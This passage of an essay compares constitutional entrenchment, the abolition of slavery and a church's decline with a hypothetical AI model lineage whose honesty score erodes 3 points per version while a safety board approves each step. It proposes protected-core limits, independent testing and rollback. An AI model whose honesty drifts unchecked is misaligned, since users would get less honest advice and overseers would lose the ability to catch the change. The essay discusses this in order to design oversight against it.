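Germany's written list answers part of the objection, because the constitution's drafters chose the core before anyone knew which amendments would test it. But it gives more power to founders, who can be badly wrong. The United States Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Later generations can also misuse unamendable clauses. *The Purposive Entrenchment of Constitutional Identity* (2025) argues that a Bangladeshi amendment making parts of the constitution unamendable was itself unconstitutional because it took away the power of judicial review.

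A protected text may also matter less than what people do under it. In *Coups not sole way to weaken democracy*, Roy reports a warning by Justice Vikram Nath of India's Supreme Court that seemingly lawful measures can gradually undermine institutions. Nath also said that courts can't make up for this by taking over the institutions' work. In LiveLaw's *Constitutional Democracy Can Be Weakened Gradually By Measures That Appear Lawful* (2026), he distinguishes having a constitution from practising constitutionalism. An AI lineage's values could erode in a similar way if each new model applied the published principles a little more loosely, even if the wording never changed.

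### A draft limit for an AI lineage

The company in the example could combine the two approaches in a rule like this:

- **Core.** The rule names a few protected values, such as honesty, concern for human life and acceptance of correction by people. No version may differ from the reference by more than 15 points on any of them.
- **Everything else.** Tone, taste and most opinions may change freely, but the company measures and publishes the changes.
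- **Changing the core.** A new core value or reference requires published reasons, a waiting period, a bridge test, and approval from a body that didn't build the model. Each reference expires after five years unless that body renews it.

The core needs a number because scores always move a little. A court can ask whether an amendment affects human dignity at all, but nearly every model would fail a rule that forbade any change in its honesty score. The figure of 15 is still a convention, like a voting age. The company could defend it by showing that it is well above ordinary test noise and small enough that users wouldn't find the assistant noticeably less honest. Like the clause that protected the slave trade, the limit has an expiry date, which is included in case the reference was wrong.

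### Three test cases

The next test is whether any of these limits gives sensible verdicts on three cases.

The first example is the abolition of slavery. Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of free adults in a colonial power who accept slavery falls from 80% in 1750 to 5% in 1900, dropping 12.5 percentage points in each of six generations.

The second is a church that keeps 79% of its families each generation. If nobody joins or returns, 31% remain after five generations, a fall of 69 points. The largest fall, 21 points, comes in the first generation.

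In the third case, the model lineage lost 3 points of honesty in each of 12 versions. Suppose the company's safety board approved every step but would have immediately refused to replace a model scoring 90 with one scoring 54.

A 3-point cap would forbid almost any change between human generations, so the human cases have looser limits of 25 points per generation and 50 points in total. The model lineage keeps its limits of 3 points per generation and 15 in total. The anchored rule undoes a fifth of the accumulated change before each new step, for instance through schools that teach the founders' values or a church that wins back a fifth of the missing families.

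| Limit | Abolition of slavery | Decline of a church | Model lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Cumulative | Refuses in generation 5 | Refuses in generation 3 | Refuses version 6 |
| Anchored | Slows: 34% still accept slavery in 1900, not 5% | Slows: 49% of families remain, not 31% | Slows: honesty falls 14 points, not 36 |
| Protected core | Allows if the core is equal human worth, refuses if it is property | Allows if the core is freedom of belief, refuses if it is the creed | Refuses version 6 if honesty is in the core |
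| Endorsement on reflection | Probably allows | Unclear | Refuses |

The per-step and cumulative limits treat all three cases alike, although abolition was an improvement and the safety board would have rejected the model lineage's total change. Choosing different numbers helps only a little. Acceptance of slavery fell by 75 points and church membership by 69, so any cumulative cap that allowed abolition would also allow the church's entire decline. A per-generation cap of 15 points would allow abolition and block the church's first losses, but only because the invented figures make abolition gradual. The same cap would have blocked a sudden emancipation like the one after the slave revolt in Haiti.

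Whether the limit allows abolition also depends on whose values are counted. Suppose half the population was enslaved in 1750 and none of the enslaved accepted slavery. Acceptance in the whole population then starts at 40% instead of 80%, and falls by 35 points instead of 75. That is within the 50-point cap, so the cumulative limit now allows abolition.

Limits by kind do better because they can distinguish the cases, but the result depends on how someone describes the core values. A planter writing a constitution might well have included property among them. A more general value, such as equal human worth, makes it easier to condemn slavery but also easier to excuse almost anything else.

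In the church example, the right verdict depends on who applies the limit. A bishop can reasonably regard the decline as a loss and try to reverse it by persuasion. A government that enforced the same limit would have to stop people from leaving, which would violate a freedom that many religious people also value. Asking whether the founders would endorse the change on reflection doesn't settle the matter either, since some might accept that their descendants had left for honest reasons and others never would.

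The model lineage is the easiest of the three to fix. The board went wrong because each request for approval compared the new version only with the previous one. If the requests had also shown the distance from the original, the board would have seen an 18-point fall by version 6. The company can also keep the original model and ask it and the new version the same questions. Nobody can question the free adults of 1750, so a limit based on what the earlier party would accept is more practical for AI than for people, at least while the people who approved the first model are still available to ask.

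### Who sets the limit

In its 2007 judgment, the Supreme Court of India held that one body should not both make the law and decide whether it has stayed within its limits. An AI developer is in the same position if it writes the limit, runs the tests and decides whether its own model has passed, and it also loses money whenever the model fails.

Elected representatives, or a panel of users and other people the system affects, could choose the core values, an independent group could design and run the tests, and the developer would be free to change everything else. The judges' ruling on their own appointments suggests that the testers need a check too, perhaps fixed terms and a duty to publish their reasons. Earlier versions of the model could help measure the change, but a successor shouldn't have a vote on its own limit, since its approval would be weak evidence that its values were good.

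Dividing the work doesn't make the choice of core correct. It only makes it harder for one group's interests to decide the matter unnoticed.

### What should follow a breach

A breach should lead first to a review, because the size of a change doesn't show whether it was bad. During the review, the company would normally keep the previous version in service, as Lonkar recommends when the evidence about an update is inconclusive. This default is sensible when the existing model is tolerable, but where existing values are doing serious harm, as they were under slavery, the review needs a deadline.

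If the review finds that the change was a mistake, the company can roll back to an earlier version. But Lonkar points out that restoring an old configuration doesn't undo what the system has already done in the world. Users may have acted on dishonest advice, and other models may have trained on its output. Companies that rent a model from a provider may have no earlier version to restore. *Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes version drift, where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, where the provider removes or replaces the model. Testing for a breach has to cover both, and a rollback after product drift is possible only if someone has kept the old model.

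Rollback is seldom acceptable for human societies. A government can repeal a law, but it would need propaganda or force to restore its citizens' former beliefs, and that may well be worse than the drift. A review can instead start a debate about the change while some people who remember the older values can still take part.

If the review finds that the change was an improvement, the company should adopt a new reference so that later versions aren't held to a mistake in the first one. Changing the reference is also the easiest way to get around the limit, since a developer under commercial pressure could call every breach an improvement and start measuring from zero again. The company should therefore keep publishing the distance from the first version, even after that version is no longer the standard. In the example, the board could still decide that an assistant scoring 54 was better than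 one scoring 90, but it would have to justify the full 36-point difference.
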